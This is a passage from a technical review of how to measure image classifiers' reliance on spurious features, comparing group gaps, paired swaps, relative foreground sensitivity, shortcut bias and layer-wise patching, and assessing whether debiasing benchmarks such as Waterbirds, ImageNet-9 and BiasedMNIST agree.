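With Just Train Twice, the object gap widened by 6.3 points, but swapping the object changed fewer predictions than before. The group gap used for BiasedMNIST would also have shown less reliance on the object. Pooled over both kinds of background in the balanced test set, the accuracy lost to a conflicting object fell from about 32 points to 16. The single-feature gap is measured only on images whose background matches, and the background helps the model less on those images when a method reduces reliance on it.

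PEEL's lead is partly due to its exact swaps, which were possible because Alavi had stored the car, object and background as separate layers. When an image generator made the edits instead, worst-group accuracy averaged 72.0%.

### What this means for BiasedMNIST

A variable's gap in BiasedMNIST is an average over the values of the other variables. The UrbanCars accuracies show how much this averaging can affect the gap. The table gives the group gap for the background in one network, Alavi's ResNet-50 with standard training, on test sets that differ only in how often the object matches the class.

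| Share of images with a matching object | Group gap for the background |
|---|---|
| 100% | 9.4 points |
| 95%, as in training | 11.5 points |
| 50%, as in the UrbanCars test set | 30.4 points |
| 10%, as for each variable in the BiasedMNIST test set | 47.1 points |
| 0% | 51.3 points |

In the 5×5 version of BiasedMNIST, the five spurious variables other than digit size all match the digit in 77% of training images, but all conflict with it in 59% of test images. The published gap for digit size therefore mostly shows how a matching size affects a network's accuracy when the other five variables are misleading.

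In the linear model we can state this exactly. Let R be the margin without feature j. The classifier is right with a matching j if R + s_j > 0, and right with a conflicting j if R − s_j > 0. If the features are independent, the group gap for j is the share of test images for which

−s_j < R ≤ s_j.

The gap depends on j's salience and on how often the other evidence is balanced closely enough for j to change the answer. A debiasing method that weakens the influence of texture can therefore change the gap for letters without changing how the network uses letters. This might help explain why PGI widened ResNet-18's gap for letters while making the network more accurate. It could also explain some of the slightly larger gaps that group upweighting left for unlabelled variables in the WACV study.

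The two-class rule doesn't carry over directly to ten digits. In UrbanCars, a misleading background and a misleading object always point to the same wrong class, but in BiasedMNIST, misleading features usually point to different digits. When five variables conflict with the true digit, all five point to the same wrong digit in only about one in 6,600 images. Because the misleading evidence is more scattered, each variable's gap may depend less on the other variables than it does in UrbanCars. Measuring how much less requires accuracies for combined groups.

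### Which combined groups to report

Sorting images by the exact value of every variable gives ten million groups, but recording only whether each variable matches the digit gives 2⁶, or 64. Most of these are still nearly empty in the test set, because few images have several matching variables. If the variables are independent, the expected numbers are:

| Matching variables | Number of groups | Images in each group |
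|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5,314 |
| 1 | 6 | 590 |
| 2 | 15 | 66 |
| 3 | 20 | 7 |
| 4 | 15 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 6 | 0.09 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.01 |

The first seven groups are large enough to report. Comparing accuracy when only digit size matches with accuracy when nothing matches would isolate the effect of size while all the other variables conflict, with a standard error of about two points. The 15 groups with two matching variables could roughly indicate which pairs interact, but each accuracy would have a standard error of up to six points.

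The existing test set can't be used to measure a counterpart to the UrbanCars single-feature gaps, because that requires images where one variable conflicts and the other five match. A second test set drawn from the same distribution as the training data would have about 390 such images per variable in every 10,000. To fill all 64 groups evenly, an experimenter could instead generate a test set of the same size in which each variable matches half the time, giving about 156 images per group.

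## Which other measures come closer to a model's dependence on a feature?

Unlike the group gap, a *paired swap* tests reliance by comparing a model's outputs on two versions of the same image. The experimenter changes one feature and leaves the rest of the image alone. The *flip rate* is the share of swaps that change the predicted label.

### Paired swaps

Suppose each swap replaces a feature value that matches the class with one that conflicts. Let a be the share of images on which the answer goes from right to wrong, b the share on which it goes from wrong to right, and c the share on which one wrong answer replaces another. Then

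accuracy lost = a − b, and flip rate = a + b + c.

If changing the feature turns 20% of answers from right to wrong, 15% from wrong to right and 10% from one wrong answer to another, accuracy falls by only 5 points. The flip rate is 45%, because it includes changes that cancel out in accuracy. On BiasedMNIST, where ResNet-18 is usually wrong, many flips could go from one wrong digit to another. It would therefore help to report the three kinds of flip separately, and to count the flips towards the digit paired with the feature's new value.

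These swaps are easy to make in BiasedMNIST. Swapping the background of a photograph is harder, because the new scene differs from the old one in many ways. In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) used a control to account for these differences. They studied three vision-language models, which classify an image by comparing it with text descriptions of the classes. For each of the 5,794 test birds in Waterbirds, they made four composites (23,176 in total), keeping the bird's position and size fixed.

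They then compared two kinds of swap. A type swap replaces a land background with a water background or vice versa, while a control swap replaces a background with another of the same type. The table shows how much each kind of swap changed the *margin*, which is the score of the originally predicted class minus the score of the other class. The last column is derived from the ratios.

| Model | Mean change from type swap, divided by mean change from control | 95% interval | Control change as a share of type-swap change |
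|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP | 1.67 | 1.63 to 1.72 | 60% |
| LAION CLIP | 1.56 | 1.52 to 1.60 | 64% |
| SigLIP | 1.39 | 1.35 to 1.43 | 72% |

Replacing one scene with another of the same type moved SigLIP's margin 72% as much as switching between land and water. Differences in lighting and detail or flaws in the composites could explain that part of the change, which without the control would look like an effect of land versus water. SigLIP also missed the study's criterion, which required the lower end of the interval to reach 1.5.

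The ratios use absolute changes, so they don't show whether the background affected the models in the expected direction, but the accuracies do. Moving birds to their usual type of background raised accuracy in all 12 combinations of model, text prompts and bird group, and moving them away from it lowered accuracy in all 12.

A ratio also doesn't show how large the dependence is. A model whose margin moves by 5 after a type swap and 3 after a control swap has the same ratio as one whose margin moves by 0.5 and 0.3. Sahoo and colleagues report changes in scores and accuracy but no flip rate, so we don't know how many answers changed.

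The measured effect also depends on which output is tracked. The average of the two class scores changed only 1.04 to 1.09 times as much after type swaps as after controls, so an experimenter who tracked that average would have found almost no effect of the background's type.

Some systems answer only when the margin is large enough, so a change in the margin can matter even when the predicted class stays the same. Sahoo and colleagues set the threshold so that the models answered for about 80% of images. At that threshold, the models answered for one group of birds 13.3 to 22.0 percentage points less often than for images overall, the largest shortfall of any group.

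### Relative foreground sensitivity

Raw drops in accuracy are hard to compare between models that differ in how well they cope with damaged images. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, addressed this with a normalised measure. They collected object outlines for about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes, then added random noise to either the object or the background. *Relative foreground sensitivity*, or RFS, is

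RFS = (a_bg − a_fg) / (2 × min(ā, 1 − ā)),

where a_bg is accuracy with a noisy background, a_fg is accuracy with a noisy object, and ā is their mean. RFS runs from −1 to 1, and positive values mean that noise on the object does more harm.

The denominator is the largest difference possible between the two accuracies at that mean. If the mean is 80%, they can be at most 40 points apart (100% and 60%). If it is 30%, they can be at most 60 points apart (60% and 0%). On a graph of a_fg against a_bg, models that are equally sensitive to both regions lie on the diagonal, and RFS is a model's distance from the diagonal divided by the largest distance possible at the same mean accuracy.

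| Invented model | Noisy background | Noisy object | Difference | Largest possible difference | RFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 40% | 20 points | 100 points | 0.2 |
| B | 90% | 70% | 20 points | 40 points | 0.5 |
| C | 98% | 94% | 4 points | 8 points | 0.5 |

Models A and B have the same difference but different RFS, because B's difference is a larger share of the maximum possible at its accuracy. The same normalisation, applied to the group gap for digit colour, again gives OccamResNet a higher value than ResNet-18 (0.82 against 0.52). When both accuracies are near 100%, as with model C, a few images can change RFS a great deal, and when both are exactly 100%, RFS is undefined.

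Moayeri and colleagues froze networks that others had trained, added a linear classifier to each, and tested them at seven noise levels. All networks were more than 90% accurate on clean images. ResNets with adversarial training had the lowest RFS, well below that of ordinary ResNets. Training without class labels, by contrasting images with each other or with captions, also tended to lower it. RFS rose with the noise level in vision transformers, which process an image as a set of small patches, but stayed mostly stable in ResNets. A ranking of the two architectures can therefore depend on how much noise the experimenter adds.

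The group also compared these results with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influence a prediction. On average, the maps overlapped with the objects about equally in all the models, despite large differences in RFS. A map that mostly covers the object is therefore weak evidence that a model ignores the background.

Relative foreground sensitivity (RFS) compares a model's sensitivity to noise in the foreground and in the background, so it can't measure reliance on the background alone. Two models can have the same RFS even if noise in either region severely disrupts one and barely affects the other. Background noise also differs from a misleading background because it may disturb how the network processes the nearby object, even if the network has never associated the scenery with a class.

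### Reliance beyond the statistical optimum

If a feature carries information about the label that other features lack, even the most accurate possible classifier uses it. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) therefore measures how much more a model relies on a feature than that classifier would. The paper distinguishes a feature's *predictivity*, how reliably it indicates the label, from its *availability*, how easily a model can extract it.

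Their artificial data have a core feature and a less predictive or equally predictive shortcut. The program makes each example as follows:

1. Choose a class y, either −1 or +1.
2. Draw a shortcut value z_s and a core value z_c from normal distributions with means yμ_s and yμ_c and a variance of 1. Within each class, the two values have a correlation of 0.6.
3. Multiply each value by an amplitude, α_s or α_c, and place it along its own random direction in a space of 100 dimensions. The sum of the two results is the model's input.

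The predictivity of a feature is the probability that its sign matches y, and it increases with μ. The ratio α_s/α_c controls the shortcut's relative availability. Changing this ratio does not change the information in the input, so the ideal classifier's predictions do not depend on the amplitudes.

In the main experiments, the core feature's predictivity was 0.9. If the shortcut's predictivity is 0.85, the ideal classifier gives the core value about 2.5 times the weight of the shortcut value. If the shortcut's predictivity is about 0.78, the ideal classifier ignores the shortcut, because the core value already contains all the useful information in it. A classifier using only the shortcut would still be right about 78% of the time.

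To measure reliance, Hermann and colleagues gave each model a grid of 900 combinations of z_s and z_c. They compared its answers with a rule that uses only the shortcut and a rule that uses only the core feature. Reliance is the difference between the two agreements, on a scale from −1 to 1, and

shortcut bias = reliance of the model − reliance of the ideal classifier.

When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, neural networks relied more on the one that was more available. If the shortcut's amplitude was large enough, they relied more on it even when it was less predictive than the other feature. This bias grew with the number of layers and was larger in networks with nonlinear units than in linear ones.

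A mathematical analysis of wide networks with one hidden layer supports the same conclusion. Under several approximations, a network with ReLU units, which are a common nonlinear type, is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product of amplitude and μ. If the shortcut has a predictivity of 0.85 and the core feature 0.9, the shortcut needs an amplitude only about 1.24 times that of the core feature to have the stronger influence. A linear network has no such bias towards availability. The analysis predicts the direction of the bias but not its size in practice.

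The group then tested ResNet-18 on images containing a coloured circle and a coloured square. The model relied more on the larger shape, even when that shape's colour predicted the class less reliably. This may help explain why backgrounds, which usually cover more pixels than objects, have so much influence. On Waterbirds, the group kept the predictivity of the bird at 0.99 and varied that of the background. ResNet-18's accuracy on mismatched images fell much faster than the ideal classifier's as the background became more predictive. Enlarging the birds or removing patches or colour from the background raised accuracy on those images.

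Shortcut bias measures only a model's excess reliance on a feature, not its total reliance. In Arjovsky's Colored MNIST, colour predicts the training labels better than shape does, so a network that used only colour would have no shortcut bias, even though it would fail as soon as the colours changed. In BiasedMNIST, shape alone is enough to predict the labels, so any reliance on the planted cues is excess.

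Finding the ideal classifier requires knowing how the features and labels are distributed. This can be known for artificial data, but for photographs it requires assumptions about how well the object itself identifies the class. Availability is also hard to measure independently in photographs. Hermann and colleagues infer it from the part of the model's reliance that predictivity doesn't explain, then check the inference by editing the background.

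### Replacing internal states layer by layer

The measures so far treat the network as a closed box. Wang and Lu also traced where a cue's influence can still be removed inside it, in four steps:

1. Run the network on an image with the cue and on a matching image without it, and store the internal states at every layer.
2. At one layer of the original run, replace the states at the cue's position with those from the cue-free run.
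3. Let the remaining layers finish, and record the score of the originally predicted class.
4. Repeat this separately for each layer.

*Withdrawability* at a layer is the share of the cue's effect that the replacement removes:

W = (score with cue − score after replacement) / (score with cue − score without cue).

Suppose the score is 8 with the cue and 5 without it. If replacing the states at the cue's position lowers the score to 5.3 at an early layer, W is 0.9 there. If the same replacement at a late layer lowers the score only to 7.4, W is 0.2. The cue still affects the answer just as much, but by the late layer its influence no longer depends mainly on the states at its original position.

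The study also measured *locality*, the share of the difference between the two runs that remains at the cue's position. It used ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on Waterbirds and UrbanCars. In 79.6% to 88.5% of image and cue pairs, locality fell before withdrawability did. In 86.2% to 93.1% of pairs, withdrawability fell and stayed low, which Wang and Lu call "lock-in", typically starting 57% to 66% of the way through the network.

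Output accuracy can't show this change, because it stays the same whichever layer carries the influence. The location affects how well corrections work. The best correction before lock-in gave a worst-group accuracy 6.1 to 8.6 points higher than the best correction after it.

A related comparison shows how much influence can remain behind a good accuracy score. The *normalised cue residual* is the distance between a corrected network's predictions and its cue-free predictions, divided by the distance before correction. Zero means that the cue has no remaining effect. These are the results for Waterbirds, averaged over both architectures:

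| Procedure | Worst-group accuracy | Normalised cue residual |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 75.8% | 0.89 |
| Group DRO | 91.0% | 0.64 |
| Correction at the best fixed layer | 91.4% | 0.27 |
| Correction at a layer chosen for each image | 93.8% | 0.14 |

Group DRO and the fixed-layer correction have almost the same worst-group accuracy, but the background affects Group DRO's predictions much more. The exact residuals for separately trained networks are harder to interpret, because a network without any correction should score 1 by the stated definition, yet standard training scores 0.89.

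Some lock-in follows from the architecture. Vision transformers often collect information from the whole image in a separate global state, which the method never replaces. Once the cue has influenced that state, replacing the states of the image patches can't remove its influence. The method also needs a mask of the cue and a good cue-free image. And because it keeps only pairs in which removing the cue lowers the score enough, its percentages describe only those pairs.

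### Testing the measures on models with known reliance

All these measures need to be tested on models whose reliance is already known, but a model doesn't necessarily learn a correlation planted in its training data. *DECAF* (You, 2026) trained five kinds of model on tabular data in which the effect of one feature was supposed to reverse with the context. The effect reversed in 82% of cases for random forests and 74% for neural networks, but almost never for the other three kinds, where it mostly disappeared.

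*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) instead builds the reliance into 130 object-recognition models. Each model combines two existing systems, one that detects an object, such as a bird, and one that checks for an attribute, such as a beach. If both are present, the model returns the object detector's full score. If the attribute is missing, it lowers that score by an amount that depends on a strength setting, α. The paper describes α inconsistently, but in its results 0.9 means strong reliance and 0.5 means weak reliance. The models cover 18 kinds of reliance, including reliance on the object's colour, its material, its setting, and the age or gender of the person with it.

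The group used these models to test an AI agent that looks for reliance by proposing a cue, generating or editing images, and checking the models' scores. Its descriptions predicted the scores better after several rounds of checking, and better for strong reliance than for weak. In ten additional models with two cues each, the agent found both cues in four of the five models that required both to be present, but in only one of the five where either was enough. One of the detectors gave higher scores to benches that were wooden or on a beach, but the agent's final description was of traditional park benches in natural settings.

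A simple rule attached to a detector is probably still easier to find than a dependence spread through a trained network. The ground truth is also imperfect, because the system that checks for a beach can make mistakes and the object detector may have unknown dependencies of its own.

A study by You took a different approach, using 72 classifiers for ImageNet-9. Of these, 24 were existing ImageNet models, and the other 48 came from training six architectures twice on each of four kinds of image: original photographs, objects on random backgrounds, objects on backgrounds from the next class, and objects without backgrounds. The classifiers covered a wide range of background dependence, which You measured from their behaviour rather than assumed from their training.

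The method under test, DECAF, starts with a paired swap. For the same object on two backgrounds, it compares the probability of the correct class while both images gradually emerge from a common blurred image. It sorts the differences along the way into three components:

- If the final difference is at least 0.02, earlier differences in the same direction count as evidence.
- In that case, differences in the opposite direction count as contradiction.
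- If the final difference is smaller than 0.02, all the earlier differences count as fragility.

In 8,289 comparisons drawn from 32 of the classifiers, the models behaved differently although the total size of the response was nearly equal. The largest component of the response matched an independently observed behaviour in 96.4% of cases, compared with 35.0% for total size alone. That baseline was weak, because the total alone can't be used to choose among the three components.

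A harder comparison used AUROC, the chance that a case with a given behaviour gets a higher score than a case without it. For finding images where a new background seriously harmed the prediction, the final difference alone, which comes from an ordinary paired swap, reached 0.960, slightly above the 0.930 for evidence. This is expected, because the harm is itself a result of that swap.

DECAF was more useful when the swap had almost no effect on the finished images. For some of those pairs, blurring the background, adding noise or shuffling patches of the background still made the answers unstable. Fragility identified these pairs with an AUROC of 0.878, compared with 0.433 for total response. A background that seems harmless in a clean photograph may still matter when the image is degraded.

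### What edited images can get wrong

The route from one image to another can change the result even when both end points stay the same. Revealing the pictures patch by patch, instead of changing them gradually from a blurred image, raised the total response by nearly 80%. Evidence hardly changed, but fragility more than quadrupled. For random backgrounds, rankings of the models by total response had a correlation of only 0.17 between the two routes, compared with 0.86 for rankings by evidence. A direct swap avoids this problem because it uses only the finished images, though the cutting and pasting can still affect the result.

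Image generators introduce a different kind of error. When Li and colleagues prompted their generator for a person wearing a tie, it almost always drew a man, which would leave few women for comparison in a test of a tie detector. The agent needed more rounds to discover a detector's reliance on men when the generator had the same bias. When the group returned blanks for half of the agent's image requests, the agent detected the problem in 80% of the affected trials.

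Checks on real photographs can show how well results from generated images carry over. CLIP scored generated pictures of teachers 0.05 higher when the teachers were in classrooms than when they were elsewhere, but the difference was only 0.02 for real photographs. The agent had found that YOLOv8, an object detector, scores cyclists higher in certain views, and this difference was 0.03 on generated images and 0.15 on real ones. Generated images can therefore make a dependence look larger or smaller than real ones do. But the real photographs may differ in more than the chosen attribute, so a larger difference there isn't necessarily more accurate.

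One study used 3D Shapes, a collection of 480,000 computer-drawn scenes with every combination of six properties, such as wall colour and object shape. In networks trained to recognise shape while wall colour usually matched it, the difference between the evidence scores for wall colour and shape had a correlation of 0.936 with the accuracy lost when the pairing was reversed. Each swap changed exactly one property, so editing flaws can't explain this correlation. BiasedMNIST allows the same kind of check for its colours, textures and letters. Changing digit size is a less clean test because a smaller digit also has fewer pixels to show its shape.

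## Do these benchmarks agree with each other about which methods work?

In the WACV experiments, Group DRO did better than standard training on CelebA but worse on BiasedMNIST. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) found similar disagreements among other widely used benchmarks. It took worst-group accuracies from *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which compared about 20 methods on 12 datasets, and calculated how strongly the methods' scores were correlated between each pair of datasets.

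The methods' results on Waterbirds and CelebA were only mildly correlated. Their results on Waterbirds were negatively correlated with those on NICO++, a collection of photographs with 60 classes and six contexts such as grass and water. DFR, which retrains a network's last layer on balanced groups, ranked first on Waterbirds with 91.0% but second-last on NICO++ with 23.7%.

That reversal depends heavily on one method, DFR. Across the 19 methods in Yang's tables, the correlation between results on the two datasets is about −0.15, and without DFR it is about +0.18. The reversal also depends on group labels. When Yang and colleagues withheld them, DFR balanced classes instead of groups and came first on both datasets. NICO++ has up to 360 groups, some of them very small, so balancing groups probably left DFR with too few images. DFR's average accuracy there was also low, at 75.6% compared with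 84.5% for standard training, so its poor result was not just bad luck with one small group. Overall, the figures show that the two benchmarks barely agree, not that they rank methods in opposite orders.

### Three tests for a benchmark

Bell and colleagues then used Yang's software to evaluate 22 methods. They proposed that a benchmark for debiasing methods should pass three tests:

1. Standard training fails on it. The accuracies of a network with standard training should differ between groups.
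2. Methods get different scores. Their worst-group accuracies should be spread out.
3. Similar benchmarks agree. The more two benchmarks differ in how much the spurious correlation adds to the difficulty of the task, the less their scores should agree.

The table gives results for nine of the datasets. Both spreads are standard deviations in percentage points. The last column shows how quickly agreement with other benchmarks falls as the difference in K (explained below) grows. Higher values are better.

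| Benchmark | K | Spread between groups | Spread between methods | Fall in agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 1.35 | 31.52 | 22.94 | 0.33 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.57 | 11.01 | 0.41 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.80 | 35.68 | 22.45 | 0.24 |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.47 | 2.96 | −0.01 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 0.18 | 9.84 | 2.95 | 0.15 |
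| ImageNet-9 | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |
| MultiNLI (pairs of sentences) | −0.15 | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 |

Bell's group built two of these datasets as checks. Citybirds is Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds, and its results were much like those on the original. In Animals vs. Plants, the spurious feature is whether a photograph comes from Asia or Europe, which a network can hardly detect.

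Bell and colleagues concluded that ImageNet-9 fails all three tests, while Animals vs. Plants and MultiNLI fail only the third. They set no numerical thresholds for passing, and some margins are small. On the second test, ImageNet-9 failed with a spread of 2.16 points and Animals vs. Plants passed with 2.96. The third test also relies on little data, since each slope comes from at most ten comparisons with other benchmarks.

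### What K measures

K compares two networks with the same architecture. One has standard training. The other uses group upweighting, which gives images from small groups more weight, so relying on the spurious feature costs it more. Then

K = log [P(correct labels in the worst group | reweighted network) / P(correct labels in the worst group | standard network)].

Suppose the standard network assigns a probability of 0.2 to the correct label for an image of a waterbird on land, and the reweighted network assigns 0.6. The log ratio for that image is ln 3, or 1.10. As written, the formula multiplies the probabilities for all the images in the group, but the published values are so small that they are probably averages per image. If so, the K of 1.32 for Waterbirds means that reweighting makes the correct labels about 3.7 times as probable, and the factor for Colored MNIST is about 2.2.

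Bell's group checked K by altering Waterbirds and CelebA. K rose when they strengthened the correlation between label and feature. On Waterbirds, it also rose when they added noise to the birds, which made the background more useful by comparison. It fell when they added noise to the backgrounds or replaced them with plain grey. Wrong group labels made K less sensitive to the correlation.

A more common measure of a spurious correlation is the mutual information between the label Y and the feature A:

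I(Y; A) = Σ P(y, a) log [P(y, a) / (P(y) P(a))].

Mutual information depends only on how often labels and features occur together. It would stay the same if noise replaced every background in Waterbirds, although a network could then no longer use the background. It also doesn't reflect how hard the birds are to recognise. In Yang's tables, mutual information is 0.37 for Waterbirds and 0.06 for CelebA, yet CelebA has the higher K.

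However, K can also be high when the spurious correlation is weak. In CheXpert, the mutual information between the label and the patient's race and gender is below 0.001, but K is slightly higher than for Waterbirds. One of CheXpert's two classes makes up 90% of the images. Each group combines a class with a feature value, so reweighting the groups also gives the rare class more weight. This class imbalance probably accounts for most of CheXpert's K.

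### Which ImageNet-9 images did Bell's group use?

The verdict from Bell and colleagues very probably applies to accuracy on MIXED-RAND, in which Xiao and colleagues placed each object on a background from a random class. Bell and colleagues describe their ImageNet-9 benchmark as the ORIGINAL images, but they also say they followed Yang's procedure exactly, and Yang's software uses ORIGINAL images only for training and tests on MIXED-RAND. Their best score of 78.22% also matches Yang's 78.2% for the same method. The verdict doesn't apply to the BG-gap, which also requires MIXED-SAME.

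The choice of groups is a more serious problem. The software has no background labels for ImageNet-9, so it treats the nine classes as the groups, and the "worst group" is the class with the lowest accuracy. Because all nine classes are the same size, reweighting gives every image the same weight. The two networks that K compares are therefore trained in essentially the same way, and K will be close to zero however much they rely on the background. In Yang's results, standard training and reweighting have identical accuracies on ImageNet-9.

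The spread of 0.65 points between groups is also hard to explain. In Yang's results for standard training, average accuracy is 88.4% and accuracy on the worst class is 81.0%. With nine classes of equal size, the standard deviation across classes must be between about 2.6 and 10 points, which is less than the 12.65 points for Waterbirds but far more than 0.65.

### Ranking methods and measuring reliance

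A dataset that is bad for ranking debiasing methods can still be good for measuring what a model relies on. Suppose ten methods all left a BG-gap of 14 points. ImageNet-9 couldn't rank them, but it would correctly show that all ten networks still used the background. Likewise, Bell's results don't cast doubt on the BG-gaps that Xiao's group measured.

CheXpert, by contrast, passes all three tests and separates the methods clearly, but race and gender are almost unrelated to its labels. A method may do well there because it handles a rare class well, so its score is weak evidence of how much it relies on race or gender.

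Bell and colleagues didn't test either of Shrestha's BiasedMNIST datasets. K would be of little use on the 5×5 version, because almost every test group that has any images has only one. An experimenter can still measure the gap between majority and minority groups for each bias variable.

ImageNet-9 may also be more useful for ranking methods than Bell's results suggest. In the comparison by Sarridis and colleagues, the six debiasing methods that trained successfully differed by up to 8.2 points on MIXED-RAND, but by only 3.8 on ORIGINAL. MAVias came first on MIXED-RAND and fifth on ORIGINAL, so the ranking depends on the choice of test images.

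### From one dataset to another

For a new dataset, Bell and colleagues recommend using the method that did best on the valid benchmark with the closest K. They tried this on eight datasets, comparing the recommended method with Group DRO, which had the best average over all benchmarks, and ReSample, which draws equally from every group and had the best average over the valid ones. The recommended method did at least as well as both on five of the eight datasets.

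The average scores are less encouraging. Over the eight datasets, using the method that did best on the closest benchmark gave a mean worst-group accuracy of 71.8%, compared with 72.3% for ReSample and 71.5% for Group DRO. ReSample had some advantage, because Bell's group chose it partly based on its results on the same datasets. The recommendation's largest error was on MetaShift, whose closest match was Colored MNIST, a toy dataset. The best method on Colored MNIST was LISA, which trains on blends of images. LISA scored 72.3% on MetaShift, and ReSample scored 80.0%.

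Sarridis and colleagues found that the same method can perform very differently on Waterbirds and UrbanCars. EnD, which pushes apart the internal representations of images that share a spurious feature, had a worst-group accuracy of 94.7% on Waterbirds but only 47.5% on UrbanCars. Domain Independent training, which gives each value of the spurious feature its own output layer, scored 91.6% on Waterbirds and 86.1% on UrbanCars. They attribute such differences to the second spurious feature in UrbanCars.

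Differences in training may matter as much as the dataset. Group DRO scored 20.0% on UrbanCars in the comparison by Sarridis and colleagues, but 80.5% in Alavi's experiments on a rebuilt version of the dataset. Sarridis and colleagues took each method's settings from its original paper, and settings that suit one dataset may work poorly on another.

In their 2026 reproducibility study, Delzer and Bender tested five methods on synthetic and natural images. In the synthetic dataset, Squares, the task is to classify a small red square as dark or bright, and the spurious feature is the brightness of the background. In Camelyon17, the task is to detect cancer in tissue images, and the spurious feature is the images' colour cast, which depends on the hospital that supplied them. In Follicles, the task is to classify how mature an ovarian follicle is, and the spurious feature is the follicle's size.

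In the symmetric versions, the spurious feature matches the class in 98% of images. In the asymmetric versions, its values are evenly split in one class and strongly skewed in the other. The table shows mean per-group accuracy when methods that need group labels were given the true labels.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1% | 94.5% | 79.6% | 78.6% | 61.3% | 52.1% |
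| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3% | 78.7% | 81.3% | 72.1% | 72.6% | 63.2% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1% | 91.5% | 92.4% | 85.2% | 77.1% | 73.9% |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4% | 75.4% | 75.1% | 81.5% | 81.0% | 81.8% |
| Follicles | 72.5% | 83.9% | 79.8% | 76.6% | 79.2% | 82.7% |

P-ClArC removes the direction in the network's activations that corresponds to the spurious feature, while RR-ClArC penalises sensitivity to it. CFKD edits images until the network's prediction changes. A teacher then identifies the edited images whose true class is unchanged, and CFKD adds them to the training data.

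The five methods rank in nearly the same order on the symmetric versions of Squares, which uses synthetic images, and Camelyon17, which uses tissue images, with a rank correlation of 0.8. On the asymmetric versions, which arrange the groups differently, the order is nearly reversed, with a correlation of −0.9, although the top three methods on Camelyon17 are within a point of each other.

DFR's improvement on Follicles probably has more to do with the amount of data than with the images being natural. It could retrain on 93 images per group there, compared with eight in the other datasets. CFKD did best overall, but unlike the other methods, it had a teacher network trained on balanced data. Bender also helped develop CFKD.

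### Tuning without group labels

Comparisons between methods also depend on how the experimenter decides when to stop training. Without group labels, worst-group accuracy can't guide this decision. Yang and colleagues compared several substitutes with the best possible choice, made by looking at the test results. Relative to that choice, stopping at the highest worst-class accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy by an average of 2.4 points over 12 datasets, while stopping at the highest overall accuracy lowered it by 10.2 points.

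Worst-class accuracy helps only if failures in a rare group noticeably lower the accuracy of its class. In Delzer and Bender's symmetric datasets, a network that relied only on the spurious feature would still classify 98% of each class correctly.

Group labels are not enough for reliable model selection if the groups are tiny. With two validation images in a minority group, its accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and one image changes the mean accuracy over the four groups by 12.5 points. Delzer and Bender also repeated their tests with group labels from an automatic tool, which produced usable labels for only five of the nine dataset versions. On symmetric Squares, Group DRO scored higher with these imperfect labels (64.2%) than with the true ones (61.3%). They attribute such results to unreliable model selection.

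### The case for toy datasets

Colored MNIST passes all three of Bell's tests, so artificial images can still distinguish between methods. The main advantage of toy datasets is that the experimenter knows and controls the possible causes of a failure. SpuCoMNIST, a digit dataset in the SpuCo software package, has separate settings for how easy the spurious feature is to learn, how many labels are wrong and how many digits are corrupted. Changing one setting at a time can show why a method fails.

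On Squares, Delzer and Bender could generate images for every combination of object and background brightness and plot where the network's prediction changed. In the symmetric version, the network classified images almost entirely by the background. They couldn't make such a plot for Camelyon17 because a tissue image can't be described by two numbers.

Experiments on toy datasets also take little compute to repeat. Yang's group tried 16 combinations of settings for each method and dataset, then repeated the best one three times, training more than 10,000 models in all. Delzer and Bender corrected only one starting network per dataset version, so some of their rankings may be due to chance. Squares has 64×64 images and only 800 training examples, so most of the corrections could be repeated hundreds of times on it to see which differences between methods persist.
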